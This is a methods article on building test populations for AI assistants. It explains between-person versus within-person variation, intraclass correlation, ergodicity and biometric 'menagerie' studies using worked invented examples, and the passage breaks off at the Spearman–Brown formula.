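# Testing AI systems on varied users: differences between people and changes within one person

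## Two kinds of variation in human behaviour

Before releasing an AI system such as a chat assistant or a tutoring program, developers test it on a set of users, who may be real people or programs that imitate people. Whoever chooses these users has to account for two kinds of variation in human behaviour. Psychologists call stable differences between people *between-person variation* (or inter-individual variability). For example, some people write long, careful requests, while others write three words. Differences in one person's behaviour from one occasion to another are called *within-person variation* (or intra-individual variability). Someone who writes carefully in the morning, for instance, may write carelessly by midnight. Psychologists measure the two separately because neither can substitute for the other.

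Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It recruits 1,000 people to have one conversation each with the assistant. In ten conversations, the user misreads an answer and settles on the wrong dose, so the company records an error rate of 1%. What does that rate imply for any one of these people, who might use the assistant 200 times over the following year?

Ten errors among a thousand people, each tested in one conversation, show very little about how errors will be spread across users over a year, because quite different populations would produce the same result. Perhaps ten of the people misread answers about doses every time and the other 990 never do. If everyone has 200 conversations a year, those ten make 2,000 errors and nobody else makes any. Or perhaps everyone has a 1% chance of error in every conversation. The yearly total is again about 2,000,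 but about 87% of users get a dose wrong at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). That 1% might itself come from tiredness. If each person is exhausted in one conversation out of fifty, and errs half the time when exhausted, the overall rate is still 1%. The company would want a different remedy in each case, and one conversation per person doesn't show which one it needs. *Ecological fallacy*, a methods article, gives a parallel case from psychiatry. If 1% of a sample of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks, it does not follow that each teenager has a 1% chance of one, since a few may have attacks often and most may never have any.

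An *occasion* is one sitting at which somebody observes a person, such as a conversation, a drive or a test session. A *trait* is a characteristic that stays roughly the same in a person across occasions, such as vocabulary or a habit of double-checking. A *state* is a person's condition on one occasion, such as being tired, anxious or hurried. The *test population* is the set of users, real or simulated, together with the occasions on which each one uses the system being tested. The medicine company's test population had 1,000 users, each observed on one occasion.

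A *simulated user* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the user in a test. Developers typically give it a *persona*, a written profile to act out, such as a retired teacher who distrusts computers. A *fixed persona* stays the same on every occasion. A thousand fixed personas may provide plenty of between-person variation, but the retired teacher will never be short of sleep unless someone writes that into the profile. Running the same persona ten times gives ten different transcripts because language models choose their words partly at random, but there is no particular reason to expect that randomness to resemble the difference between a rested person and an exhausted one.

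### Splitting an observation into parts

The figures below are invented. Four people each use an assistant on three occasions, and each time an observer counts how many of twenty answers the person checks against another source before acting on them.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Late night | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Boris | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
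| Dev | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Mean of the occasion | 9.25 | 8.5 | 6.25 | 8 |

Any number in the body of the table is a sum of five parts:

observation = grand mean + person effect + situation effect + person-by-situation interaction + noise

The grand mean is 8. The person effect, a person's mean minus the grand mean, is −1 for Boris and −3 for Amira. The situation effect, a column's mean minus the grand mean, is −1.75 for late night. Adding both effects to the grand mean gives an expected 8 − 1 − 1.75 = 5.25 answers checked by Boris late at night. He checked 4, which leaves −1.25 unexplained. The same sum for Amira gives 3.25, but she checked 6, which leaves +2.75 unexplained.

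The rest is interaction and noise combined. The *person-by-situation interaction* is the part of behaviour that arises because particular people respond to the same situation differently. Perhaps Amira knows she is unreliable when tired and compensates, while Boris gives up. Noise is everything else, such as a distraction, a slip or an easy batch of questions. Nobody can separate the two with a single late night per person. If Amira checked more than expected on each of five late nights, that would suggest interaction. A tester who wants to know whether some users respond unusually to a situation therefore has to put the same users into it more than once.

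When the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of that total that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + within-person variance)

In the table, the variance of the three scores is 1 for Amira, 9 for Boris, 3 for Carla and 7 for Dev, so the average within-person variance is 5. The four personal means (5, 7, 9 and 11) have a variance of 6.67. Part of this comes from variation between occasions, because averaging three scores leaves a third of the within-person variance, or 1.67. Subtracting that gives a between-person variance of 5. The ICC is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.5, meaning that half the variation in checking comes from differences between users and half from differences between occasions.

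If the ICC were 1, each person would behave identically every time, and one conversation per person would be enough. At 0, everyone has the same long-run average and all the variation is within people, but two users may still respond to fatigue in opposite ways. The ICC also depends on which occasions were sampled. If the observer had come only in the mornings, the situation would have varied less and the ICC would probably have been higher. Because the ICC averages within-person variance across people, the value of 0.5 does not show that Boris's scores have nine times the variance of Amira's.

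### Ergodicity

Testers who observe each person once and then draw conclusions about individuals over time are assuming *ergodicity*, a concept from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic when statistics taken across many people at one moment also hold for one person over many moments. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, break this into two conditions. The process must be stationary, meaning that each person's averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these quantities are the same for everyone in the population.

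A person's behaviour is not stationary while they are learning. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of a researcher studying frustration among pupils learning calculus. The pupils' frustration probably falls as they improve, so a snapshot taken in the first week does not describe any pupil in the tenth. The same is true of new users learning to use an AI system. Fatigue has a similar effect over shorter periods, but Hamaker and Schuurman stress that the choice of time span matters. A user's attention may decline steadily over one evening, but the same decline recurs over a year of evenings, and the year as a whole may look fairly stable.

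Individual differences break homogeneity. Hamaker and Schuurman draw one example from a 1993 study of schoolchildren by Schmitz and Skinner. For most of the children, more effort led to better performance and then to a stronger feeling of control. Some children who felt in control then tried harder, while others relaxed and tried less, so no single description fits both groups. In a subtler, hypothetical example, everyone feels less anxious after a drink, and by the same amount. Yet a survey on a single evening finds that the people who drank more are more anxious, because people differ in their usual levels of drinking and anxiety. These differences in averages are enough to make the process non-ergodic.

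Human behaviour varies even under careful test conditions. Lundh (2022), in *The Central Role of the Concept of Person in Psychological Science*, points out that an experimenter can hold the temperature and lighting constant but not a participant's interest, expectations or understanding. These differ between people and also change within each person.

### A correlation that changes sign

In the drinking example, the relationship across people is the reverse of the relationship within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, repeat a simpler example that they credit to the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Experienced typists are faster than novices and make fewer errors, so across people, faster typing goes with higher accuracy. But any given typist who speeds up makes more errors. Here are three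 invented typists, with speed in words per minute and accuracy as the percentage of words typed correctly.

| | Relaxed | Normal | Hurried | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 wpm, 93% | 30 wpm, 90% | 40 wpm, 87% | 30 wpm, 90% |
| Jakob | 40 wpm, 96% | 50 wpm, 93% | 60 wpm, 90% | 50 wpm, 93% |
| Kofi | 60 wpm, 99% | 70 wpm, 96% | 80 wpm, 93% | 70 wpm, 96% |

The three personal means rise together, so the between-person correlation is +1. Within every row accuracy falls as speed rises, and the within-person correlation is −1. Now imagine testers who see each typist once, in whatever state that typist happens to be in. The correlation they can expect is a blend, for which Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, gives the formula. With *x* for speed and *y* for accuracy, it is

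r = √(ICCₓ × ICCᵧ) × r(between) + √((1 − ICCₓ) × (1 − ICCᵧ)) × r(within)

If we take the nine results as the complete record, the ICC is 0.8 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy. The formula gives 0.632 × 1 + 0.316 × (−1), or about 0.32. The testers would correctly report that faster typists tend to be somewhat more accurate. But if a product team urged users to type faster because of this, every user would become less accurate.

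Hamaker points out two further oddities. When the two ICCs differ, the weights add up to less than one, so the blended correlation can be closer to zero than either of the correlations that go into it. In one of Hamaker's examples, the between-person correlation is 0.5, the within-person correlation is 0.32, and the ICCs are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a one-occasion correlation of 0.246. The within-person figure can also mislead, because it need not equal the average of people's individual correlations. In the same example, half the people have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, for an average of 0.5. The pooled figure is only 0.32 because the people with weak correlations vary more from moment to moment and so get more weight.

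Such reversals also occur in real data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (2026) combines brain imaging and behavioural records from over 4,000 people, in which links between brain activity and behaviour often reversed between the two levels. Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend that holds within groups weakens or reverses once the groups are combined. The ecological fallacy is assuming, without checking, that a group result applies to the individuals in the group.

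### How far individuals depart from the group

Fisher and colleagues examined how large the gap is in ordinary psychological data, using six earlier studies that had measured the same people many times. In one, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or major depression, rated their moods four times a day for 30 days. A sleep study supplied about 925 heart readings from each of 69 people. In another study, 83 people with personality disorders filled in a daily survey for up to 100 days. Two samples, of 63 and 64 people, came from treatment trials in which participants reported their feelings ten times a day for six days before treatment began. The last sample was 535 volunteers from a Dutch diary project.

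The data can be arranged in a grid, where each row holds the whole group's measurements on one occasion and each column holds one person's measurements over time. Fisher and colleagues calculated the correlation between two variables, such as worry and depressed mood, within each row and within each column, then compared the two sets of correlations. Both sets used the same measurements, so differences between them could not come from having studied different people. The Dutch data were an exception, because only 58 of the volunteers had diaries long enough for the rows.

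The table gives the average correlation for each pair of variables, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets.

| Pair of variables | Across people on one occasion | Within one person over time |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
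| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 (0.08) | −0.35 (0.22) |
| Positive and negative feelings, personality disorder sample | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.23) |
| Positive and negative feelings, depression trial | −0.26 (0.07) | −0.33 (0.28) |
| Positive and negative feelings, mindfulness trial | −0.50 (0.09) | −0.58 (0.21) |
| Calmer positive and negative feelings, Dutch diaries | −0.66 (0.07) | −0.46 (0.21) |
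| More intense positive and negative feelings, Dutch diaries | −0.43 (0.08) | −0.39 (0.22) |

The averages agree in some rows and differ widely in others, and Fisher and colleagues counted agreement in four of the nine. In every row, the individual correlations are between 2.09 and 4 times as widely scattered as the group ones. This is the paper's headline finding, stated as variance two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations. The ratios of variances would be their squares. For depressed mood and worry, the individual correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.89. Clinicians who relied on the group figure of 0.71 would expect the two to rise and fall together in everyone, but in some patients they hardly do.

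The ratio should be interpreted with some caution because every row of the grid contains the same people. The scatter among rows reflects only how much one group's correlation changes between occasions, and a group of 78 is bound to be steady. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.75 from 78 people has a standard error of about 0.05, close to the 0.07 in the table. There was no reason to expect group correlations to scatter as widely as personal ones. The same objection applies more strongly to another comparison in the paper, where single variables varied on average 7.85 times as much within individuals as in groups. The group figures there appear to be the scatter of group averages, which shrinks automatically as groups grow.

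This objection does not explain away the variation among individuals. A personal correlation of 0.47 from about 130 ratings has a standard error near 0.07, while the personal correlations between depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a standard deviation of 0.23, so chance accounts for at most a small part of the spread. Fisher and colleagues also removed the carry-over from one survey to the next, which can distort correlations over time, and the standard deviation fell only to 0.22. People therefore differed a great deal in how their feelings were related, which the narrow margin of error around the group result did not show. A tester can likewise get a precise estimate for a group whose members differ widely.

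Two letters to the journal criticised the paper. Fisher and colleagues had written that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), Adolf and Fried replied that ergodicity guarantees that a result will carry over, but a result can carry over without it. They prefer a continuum, on which group and individual may match once the analyst has accounted for whatever makes people differ or change. They call this conditional equivalence. Researchers can reach it through statistical modelling or study design. For example, a drug trial that assigns patients to treatment at random balances out their unmeasured differences, so the effect it finds applies to the average person, provided that effects are stable over time.

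Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher adopted the phrase "conditional equivalence" in the subtitle of *Reply to Adolf and Fried*, alongside "imperatives for person-level science". The two groups seem fairly close on practice, since Adolf and Fried also accept that unconditional ergodicity is the exception in psychology and want more data from within individuals. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia answered the other letter, by Hamaker and Ryan, in *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*. Its subtitle, "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates", is a fair description of what the scatter among rows measures.

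Adolf and Fried's correction matters for anyone testing a system on a limited budget. If group results carry over to individuals once the right differences are under control, testers need to find out which differences those are, rather than run a long study of every user for every system. A result for rested, experienced users may hold quite well for one such user on a rested day, but testers need separate evidence that it holds for the same user at midnight.

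### Where the distinction comes from

William Stern, who founded differential psychology (the study of how people differ), considered both kinds of variation equally important, but most of his successors did not. *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems* attributes the shift partly to the American assessment industry, which from the early twentieth century wanted to compare people with one another. In 1957 Lee Cronbach divided psychology into two traditions. According to *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, one came from Wundt, Helmholtz and Fechner and studied processes inside a person, while the other came from Galton, James McKeen Cattell and Spearman and studied differences between people.

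A different Cattell, Raymond, gave psychologists a way to see both kinds of variation at once. His "databox" has three dimensions: persons, variables and occasions. A survey is a slice of the box that covers many people on one occasion, and a diary is a slice that covers one person on many occasions. John Nesselroade and Peter Molenaar later pioneered research that follows one person over time. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Molenaar seems to have been the first to connect the problem with ergodicity in physics. In a 2004 manifesto, he used this connection to argue that psychology as practised was incomplete because it lacked "the scientific study of the individual".

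Human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and work to the people who use them, needed the distinction for practical reasons. A cockpit or lorry cab has to be safe whoever is at the controls and whatever condition they are in that day. An employer can deal with differences between operators by selecting and training them. But even the best operator gets tired, and selection does not prevent that. Dealing with tiredness takes rest rules, alarms and controls that tolerate a slip. An engineer who knows only that 1% of operations go wrong cannot tell whether to spend money on selection and training or on these other measures.

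## Deciding what the test has to show

Before choosing any users, testers should write down the claim they want the results to support. "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to test, because it could mean that most conversations go well, that no user gets consistently bad service, or that one person can use the assistant all year without a serious mistake. Each of these claims needs a different test population.

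People who test biometric systems, which recognise individuals by their fingerprints, faces or voices, already work in this order. Under the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), testers must first decide which system, application and population they are evaluating and which aspects of performance they will measure. Those decisions determine whom they recruit and how large the test is.

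### Four claims about one assistant

The company with the medicines assistant might want to claim that 98% of conversations end with the user knowing the right dose. This is a claim about *average quality*. One conversation per person is enough to test it if users and occasions appear in roughly their real proportions (representative sampling). The company still has to decide whether to average over conversations or over users. Suppose a tenth of the users hold half of all conversations, and the assistant fails in 1% of their conversations and 3% of everyone else's. It then fails in 2% of all conversations, but the failure rate averaged over users is 2.8%.

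A regulator may care more about *quality for the worst-served people*, and ask whether anyone gets a wrong dose in more than, say, 5% of their conversations. If the company suspects that the assistant serves a particular group badly, such as people reading in a second language, it can recruit many of them for one conversation each. That gives the group's average, which may hide a few members for whom the assistant hardly ever works. If the worst-served users have nothing obvious in common, the company can find them only by observing the same people repeatedly. It also has to deliberately include rare kinds of user (coverage sampling).

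Testing *quality in people's worst moments* means checking whether the assistant still works for someone in a temporary state such as exhaustion or fear. The company could recruit people who happen to be awake at three in the morning, but many of them may be night-shift workers or seriously ill, and poor results might come from those differences rather than from tiredness. The company can rule this out by observing the same people both rested and exhausted.

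The last claim is about *reliability for one person over many uses*, for example that a typical user can go a year without getting a dose wrong. Whether this is true depends on how failures cluster in time, so testing it requires a long record of the same person.

### Three systems with the same failure rate

Suppose three assistants each fail in 2% of conversations, and each user holds 50 conversations. In system A, every conversation has an independent 2% chance of failing. System B fails in every conversation with 2% of users and never with anyone else. In system C, every user has ten failing conversations in a row in each cycle of 500, perhaps during a bout of insomnia, and the timing differs between users.

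In all three cases, users meet an average of one failure in 50 conversations. In A, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In B, 2% of users meet any failures, and they meet 50 each. In C, a run of 50 conversations overlaps the spell if it starts at any of 59 points (50 + 10 − 1) in the cycle of 500, so the chance is 59 ÷ 500, or about 12%. Because the average over all users is one failure, affected users meet an average of 1 ÷ 0.118, or between 8 and 9.

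| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who meet a failure within 50 conversations | 64% | 2% | 12% |
| Failures per affected user | 1.6 | 50 | 8.5 |
| Expected failures when 1,000 users have one conversation each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected users, of 1,000, who meet a failure in both of two consecutive conversations | 0.4 | 20 | 18 |
| The same, with the two conversations 100 apart | 0.4 | 20 | 0 |

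As with the medicines company's 1% error rate, testing each user in one conversation cannot distinguish the systems, because each system has a 2% chance of failing a randomly chosen user at a random moment. The number of failures among 1,000 users follows the same distribution in all three cases and is usually between 11 and 29. Testing a million users once each would measure the 2% rate more precisely but still would not distinguish A from B.

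A second conversation with the same users helps, but how much it helps depends on the time between the two. Two conversations in a row separate A from B and C, but B and C give nearly the same result, because someone in the middle of a bad spell looks just like someone for whom the system never works. To separate B from C, the testers have to wait until the spell is over.

Each system needs a different remedy. In A, trying again works 98% of the time, so the company can add an automatic second check while it improves the assistant for everyone. Trying again never works for the unlucky users of B. The company has to find out what these users have in common, then either redesign the assistant for them or offer them another service. In C, the conversation after a failure also fails nine times out of ten. The assistant would have to detect that a user has entered a bad spell and respond differently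 until it passes, for example by handing the user to a pharmacist.

Which system is best also depends on the claim. All three have the same average quality. B is worst for the worst-served people, since everyone in A and C has the same long-run failure rate of 2%. C has the worst moments. But B is the best choice for someone who cares only about getting through 50 conversations without a failure, because the chance of that is 98% in B, 88% in C and 36% in A.

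### Goats, lambs and wolves

Real systems mix these patterns, as speaker recognition engineers noticed early. A speaker verification system compares a voice with a stored model of the person the speaker claims to be. It can reject the true speaker (a miss) or accept an impostor (a false alarm). Engineers had long called people whom systems recognised well "sheep" and those they recognised badly "goats", but hardly anyone had studied the difference systematically, despite signs that it mattered. In one analysis of data from 1997, drawing different random sets of speakers changed the false alarm rate by a factor of nine at a fixed miss rate.

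Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, added lambs, who are easy for others to imitate, and wolves, who are good at passing for others. The data came from an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To keep differences in equipment from looking like differences between speakers, the analysis used only women recorded through one type of microphone. It included 535 comparisons of a recording with the speaker's own model, from 154 speakers. For goats, lambs and wolves alike, statistical tests rejected at the 1% level the possibility that speakers' average scores varied only by chance.

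The paper reports that the most goat-like quarter of 39 speakers accounted for 75% of the misses, but this figure probably rests on very few errors. The 39 speakers can have supplied at most 420 of the 535 comparisons, and Doddington and colleagues counted errors at a setting where the system misses 1% of the time. That implies about four misses, so 75% could mean three out of four. They also ranked the speakers using the same scores that produced the misses, which would push the misses towards the top of the ranking even if they were all due to chance. The paper's statistical tests are better evidence that speakers differ, because they used all of the scores. *Finding Difficult Speakers in Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Stoll, 2011) used more data and also found that errors were concentrated, though less extremely, with 15–25% of speakers causing half of them.

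Doddington and colleagues doubted that speakers fall into distinct classes, such as goats, and expected a continuum. They also warned that some of the differences might come from something associated with a speaker, such as the type of phone, rather than from the voice. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports a related problem in iris recognition, where the people in each class change with the system's settings.

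Part of the difficulty also comes from the occasion on which a person is recorded. Kahn, Rossato and Bonastre (2010), in *Beyond Doddington menagerie, a first step towards*, confirmed that a small number of speakers produced the worst results, but found that the recording used to build a speaker's model mattered even more than the speaker. In a follow-up, *Vérification du locuteur*, Kahn, Scheffer and colleagues (2012) built a separate model from every recording of 171 men, each of whom had at least three. They ran the same tests on the same men, changing only the model, and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. It was 4.1% with each man's best recording, 21.9% with his worst, and 12.1% with the recordings NIST had originally chosen.

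The gap between the best and worst recordings is somewhat inflated, because Kahn and colleagues picked the extremes after seeing how each recording performed, often on only a few comparisons. Only 30% of the worst recordings for one system were also the worst for a second system. Still, a man the system rejects all year may have registered on a bad day. He would then need to record his voice again, whereas a man whose voice always causes trouble needs a better system. Testers can't distinguish these two cases if they build only one model per speaker.

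### What biometric standards ask about repeat visits

The current biometric standard, which ISO/IEC reissued with corrections in 2024, cites Doddington's animals in its guidance on test size. If people have different error rates, ten attempts from each of 100 people provide less certainty than one attempt from each of 1,000. If cost didn't matter, the ideal test would have many people make one attempt each. That advice suits claims about average quality. The standard recommends several attempts per person when testers want to study ageing, growing familiarity with the system, or how much error rates differ between people.

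A separate rule requires testers to wait between a person's registration and that person's later attempts. The wait must fit the intended use, or be as long as practicable if testers do not know what interval to expect. People's features and the way they present them to the machine change over time, so a test completed in one afternoon would make the system look better than it is. Repeat visits are expensive, however, and ISO/IEC (2019) includes guidance on reducing their number in tests of mobile devices.

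Every test report must state how many visits each person made and how many attempts each visit included. A chart of each person's error rate is suggested but not required, so a company can comply while publishing only average error rates. A careful reader can still tell from the number of visits which claims the test could have supported.

### Weekly rates of crisis among chatbot users

The same gap appears in the best-known figures on chatbot users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one category. ChatGPT had over 800 million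 weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two rates to 560,000 and about 1.2 million people a week.

The published weekly rate for suicidal planning is consistent with very different yearly totals. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week. If the same users show the signs each time, the yearly total is 1.2 million people. If every user has an independent 0.15% chance each week, it is about 7.5% of users (1 − 0.9985⁵²), or 60 million. If each crisis lasts four weeks and nobody has two in a year, it is about 2%, or 16 million. These cases correspond to systems B, A and C, respectively. OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many of one week's flagged accounts it flags again in later weeks, but its October figures did not include that count.

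The answer would change what the company should test. If a small group is in lasting danger, testers should follow such people through many conversations and check that the chatbot keeps steering them towards help. If millions pass through a brief crisis, the test should include people whose condition suddenly changes after months of ordinary conversations.

The rates themselves are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in method can alter the figures considerably, and that detecting a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms. False alarms could also distort a count of repeat cases, since a novelist writing about suicide might trigger the detector every week without being in danger.

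OpenAI published test results alongside the rates. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to cause failures and stated that the error rates did not represent average use. The 91% therefore measures how the model handles difficult cases, and it doesn't mean that 9% of all conversations about self-harm and suicide go wrong.

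Newer publications have not settled how often the same people recur. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but included no new crisis rates. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health help, including almost half of those in severe distress. These figures are shares of people, not weekly rates, and seeking support is much broader than being in crisis. Other reports cover how well the systems respond. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes research finding that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk, while Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a less encouraging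 test of one safeguard.

### Matching the design to the claim

Testers can observe many people once, a few people often, or a wide range of people several times each. The last option, called a crossed design, lets testers compare people with one another and each person with themselves across occasions. It requires the most resources, and testers don't need it to support a claim about average quality.

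Observing a few people many times can miss problems that affect only a small share of users. If a company follows 20 randomly chosen users of system B for a year, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them belongs to the unlucky 2%, in which case the system will look perfect. Such a study can support a claim about typical users over time, but not a claim that every user is safe.

| Claim | Design | People | Occasions | System it would expose |
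|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | Many people once | In their real proportions | In their real proportions | None: A, B and C look alike |
| Quality for the worst-served people | Both crossed | A wide range, with rare kinds included | Several per person, spread over time | B |
| Quality in people's worst moments | Both crossed | A wide range | The same people in ordinary and bad states | C |
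| Reliability for one person over many uses | Few people often | A few typical users | A long run of ordinary use | A, and C if the run is long enough |

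## Measuring both kinds of variation in real users

To build a realistic test population, a company first has to know how much its real users vary, and how much of that variation is between people. It should measure this for a behaviour that affects how well the system works. For the medicines assistant, this could be the length of a user's messages, how many relevant details the user gives, or what the user does after the assistant makes a mistake. Each behaviour needs its own analysis, because someone may be consistent in one and erratic in another.

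The company then records the behaviour in the same people on several occasions. If the behaviour is message length, analysts usually take logarithms first, because a few 800-word messages would otherwise dominate the variance. A yes-or-no behaviour, such as giving up after an error, needs a model designed for two outcomes.

### From repeated observations to an ICC

The next step is to fit a *random-effects model*, which treats the people in the study as a random sample and estimates how much the wider population varies. In the simplest version, the one-way model, an observation is the grand mean plus a person effect plus everything else. When everyone has the same number of occasions, *k*, an analyst can fit it by hand from two figures called mean squares:

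between-person mean square (MSB) = *k* × the variance of the personal means

within-person mean square (MSW) = the average variance of each person's own scores

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain why these are enough. If researchers repeated the whole study endlessly, MSW would average out at the within-person variance. MSB would average out at the within-person variance plus *k* times the between-person variance. Subtracting MSW from MSB and dividing by *k* therefore gives an estimate of the between-person variance, and it follows that

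ICC = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW)

For the earlier table of four people who checked the assistant's answers, MSB is 3 × 6.67 = 20 and MSW is 5, so the ICC is again 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5.

Four people are far too few to trust that figure. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to calculate a confidence interval for an ICC. One of them, based on the F-distribution, gives a 95% interval here of about −0.10 to 0.95. The estimate itself is negative whenever MSW is larger than MSB. A share of variance can't be negative, so analysts usually take a negative estimate to mean that the true ICC is close to zero.

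### Crossing people with situations

The one-way model combines all the variation between a person's occasions, which suits records in which each person's occasions have nothing in common with anyone else's. But all four people in the table met the same three situations, and most of them checked less late at night. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating the ICC in all three standard ways instead of choosing a model in advance. Here, the one-way formula gives 0.50. A two-way model, which estimates the situation effect separately, gives 0.53 if that effect counts as part of the total variance and 0.62 if it doesn't. A clear gap between the two-way figures suggests that the situation shifts everyone's scores, in which case the one-way figure is misleading.

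Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, separates as many sources of variance as the study design allows. *Operationalizing undifferentiated affect* describes it as an expansion of classical test theory, which divides a score only into a true score and error. Analysts first run a G study to estimate how much variance comes from each source. They can then use those estimates in a D study to predict how reliable a different design would be.

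For an AI system, the natural design is to test every person in every situation. Suppose the same four people each describe a medical problem to the assistant in two sessions when rested and two when tired. An observer counts how many of fifteen relevant details they mention, such as age, weight and other medicines. These figures are again invented.

| | Rested, first | Rested, second | Tired, first | Tired, second | Person's mean |
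|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Boris | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 11 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Dev | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

The noise is the variance between two sessions that the same person had in the same situation, which averages 2. The other mean squares all contain noise, and those for person and situation also contain the interaction between the two. The analyst subtracts these extra components, then divides by the number of observations behind each average: four for a person, eight for a situation, and two for one person in one situation.

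| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24 | (24 − 8) ÷ 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Situation | 16 | (16 − 8) ÷ 8 | 1 | 10% |
| Person-by-situation interaction | 8 | (8 − 2) ÷ 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

On average, users give two fewer details when tired than when rested, but Boris and Carla each give four fewer, while Amira gives two more. The interaction between user and situation therefore accounts for three times as much variance as the situation itself, and a company that tested only for the average effect of tiredness would miss most of what tiredness does.

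With only one session in each state, the analyst would get one combined figure for interaction and noise of about 3 + 2 = 5, or half the total variance. Many published studies have this limitation. In *Development and validation of the peptic ulcer scale*, 153 patients answered a quality-of-life questionnaire. On the eight questions about physical health, 28% of the variance came from differences between patients, 12% from differences between questions, and 60% from what the article calls the interaction of the two. Because each patient answered each question only once, that 60% also includes all the noise.

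If someone has to rate the behaviour, the rater is another source of variance. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system*, a study of conversations between parents and teenagers, includes the rater in its statistical model along with the person, the pair and the situation. An AI company that uses a language model to score its users' messages could do the same by having more than one model, or several runs of one model, score each conversation.

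### How the shares can mislead

Suppose 1,000 people have no stable differences, and everyone's behaviour varies between occasions with a variance of 9. If an analyst averages three occasions per person, the averages will still differ, with a variance of 9 ÷ 3 = 3, because some people will happen to have three high occasions. Dividing this by the total variance of 9 suggests that a third of the variation is between people. Some analysts instead divide by the sum of the variance of the averages and the variance between occasions, which gives 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. The mean-square formula gives the true share, zero, because MSB is 3 × 3 = 9, the same as MSW. With 20 occasions per person, the false share would shrink to about 5%, so the error is largest in studies with few occasions.

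Measurement noise, by contrast, lowers the ICC, because it counts as within-person variation unless the analyst removes it. Suppose stable differences between people and real changes between occasions each have a variance of 4, so the true ICC is 0.5. If an unreliable scoring method adds noise with a variance of 8, the ICC drops to 4 ÷ (4 + 4 + 8) = 0.25, and people look more changeable than they are. Scoring every conversation four times and averaging the scores would cut the noise variance to 2 and raise the ICC to 0.40. The analyst could then estimate the remaining noise from the spread among the four scores and subtract it to recover the true ICC of 0.5.

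Language models can add a lot of this noise. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) divided 15 recorded call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models score each segment four times. The recordings and instructions were identical each time, so any disagreement between the four scores came from the model. Only 31 of 213 measures of the caller's state met the study's criteria for reliability. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2, which are now old, and newer models may be more consistent. Consistency also depends on the task. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of public figures ten times, with ICCs of 0.95 to 0.98. A famous person's reputation is probably much easier to rate consistently than a stranger's mood in a few seconds of conversation.

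Averaging over a person's occasions can also make people look more consistent than they are. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average over *k* occasions:

reliability = *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

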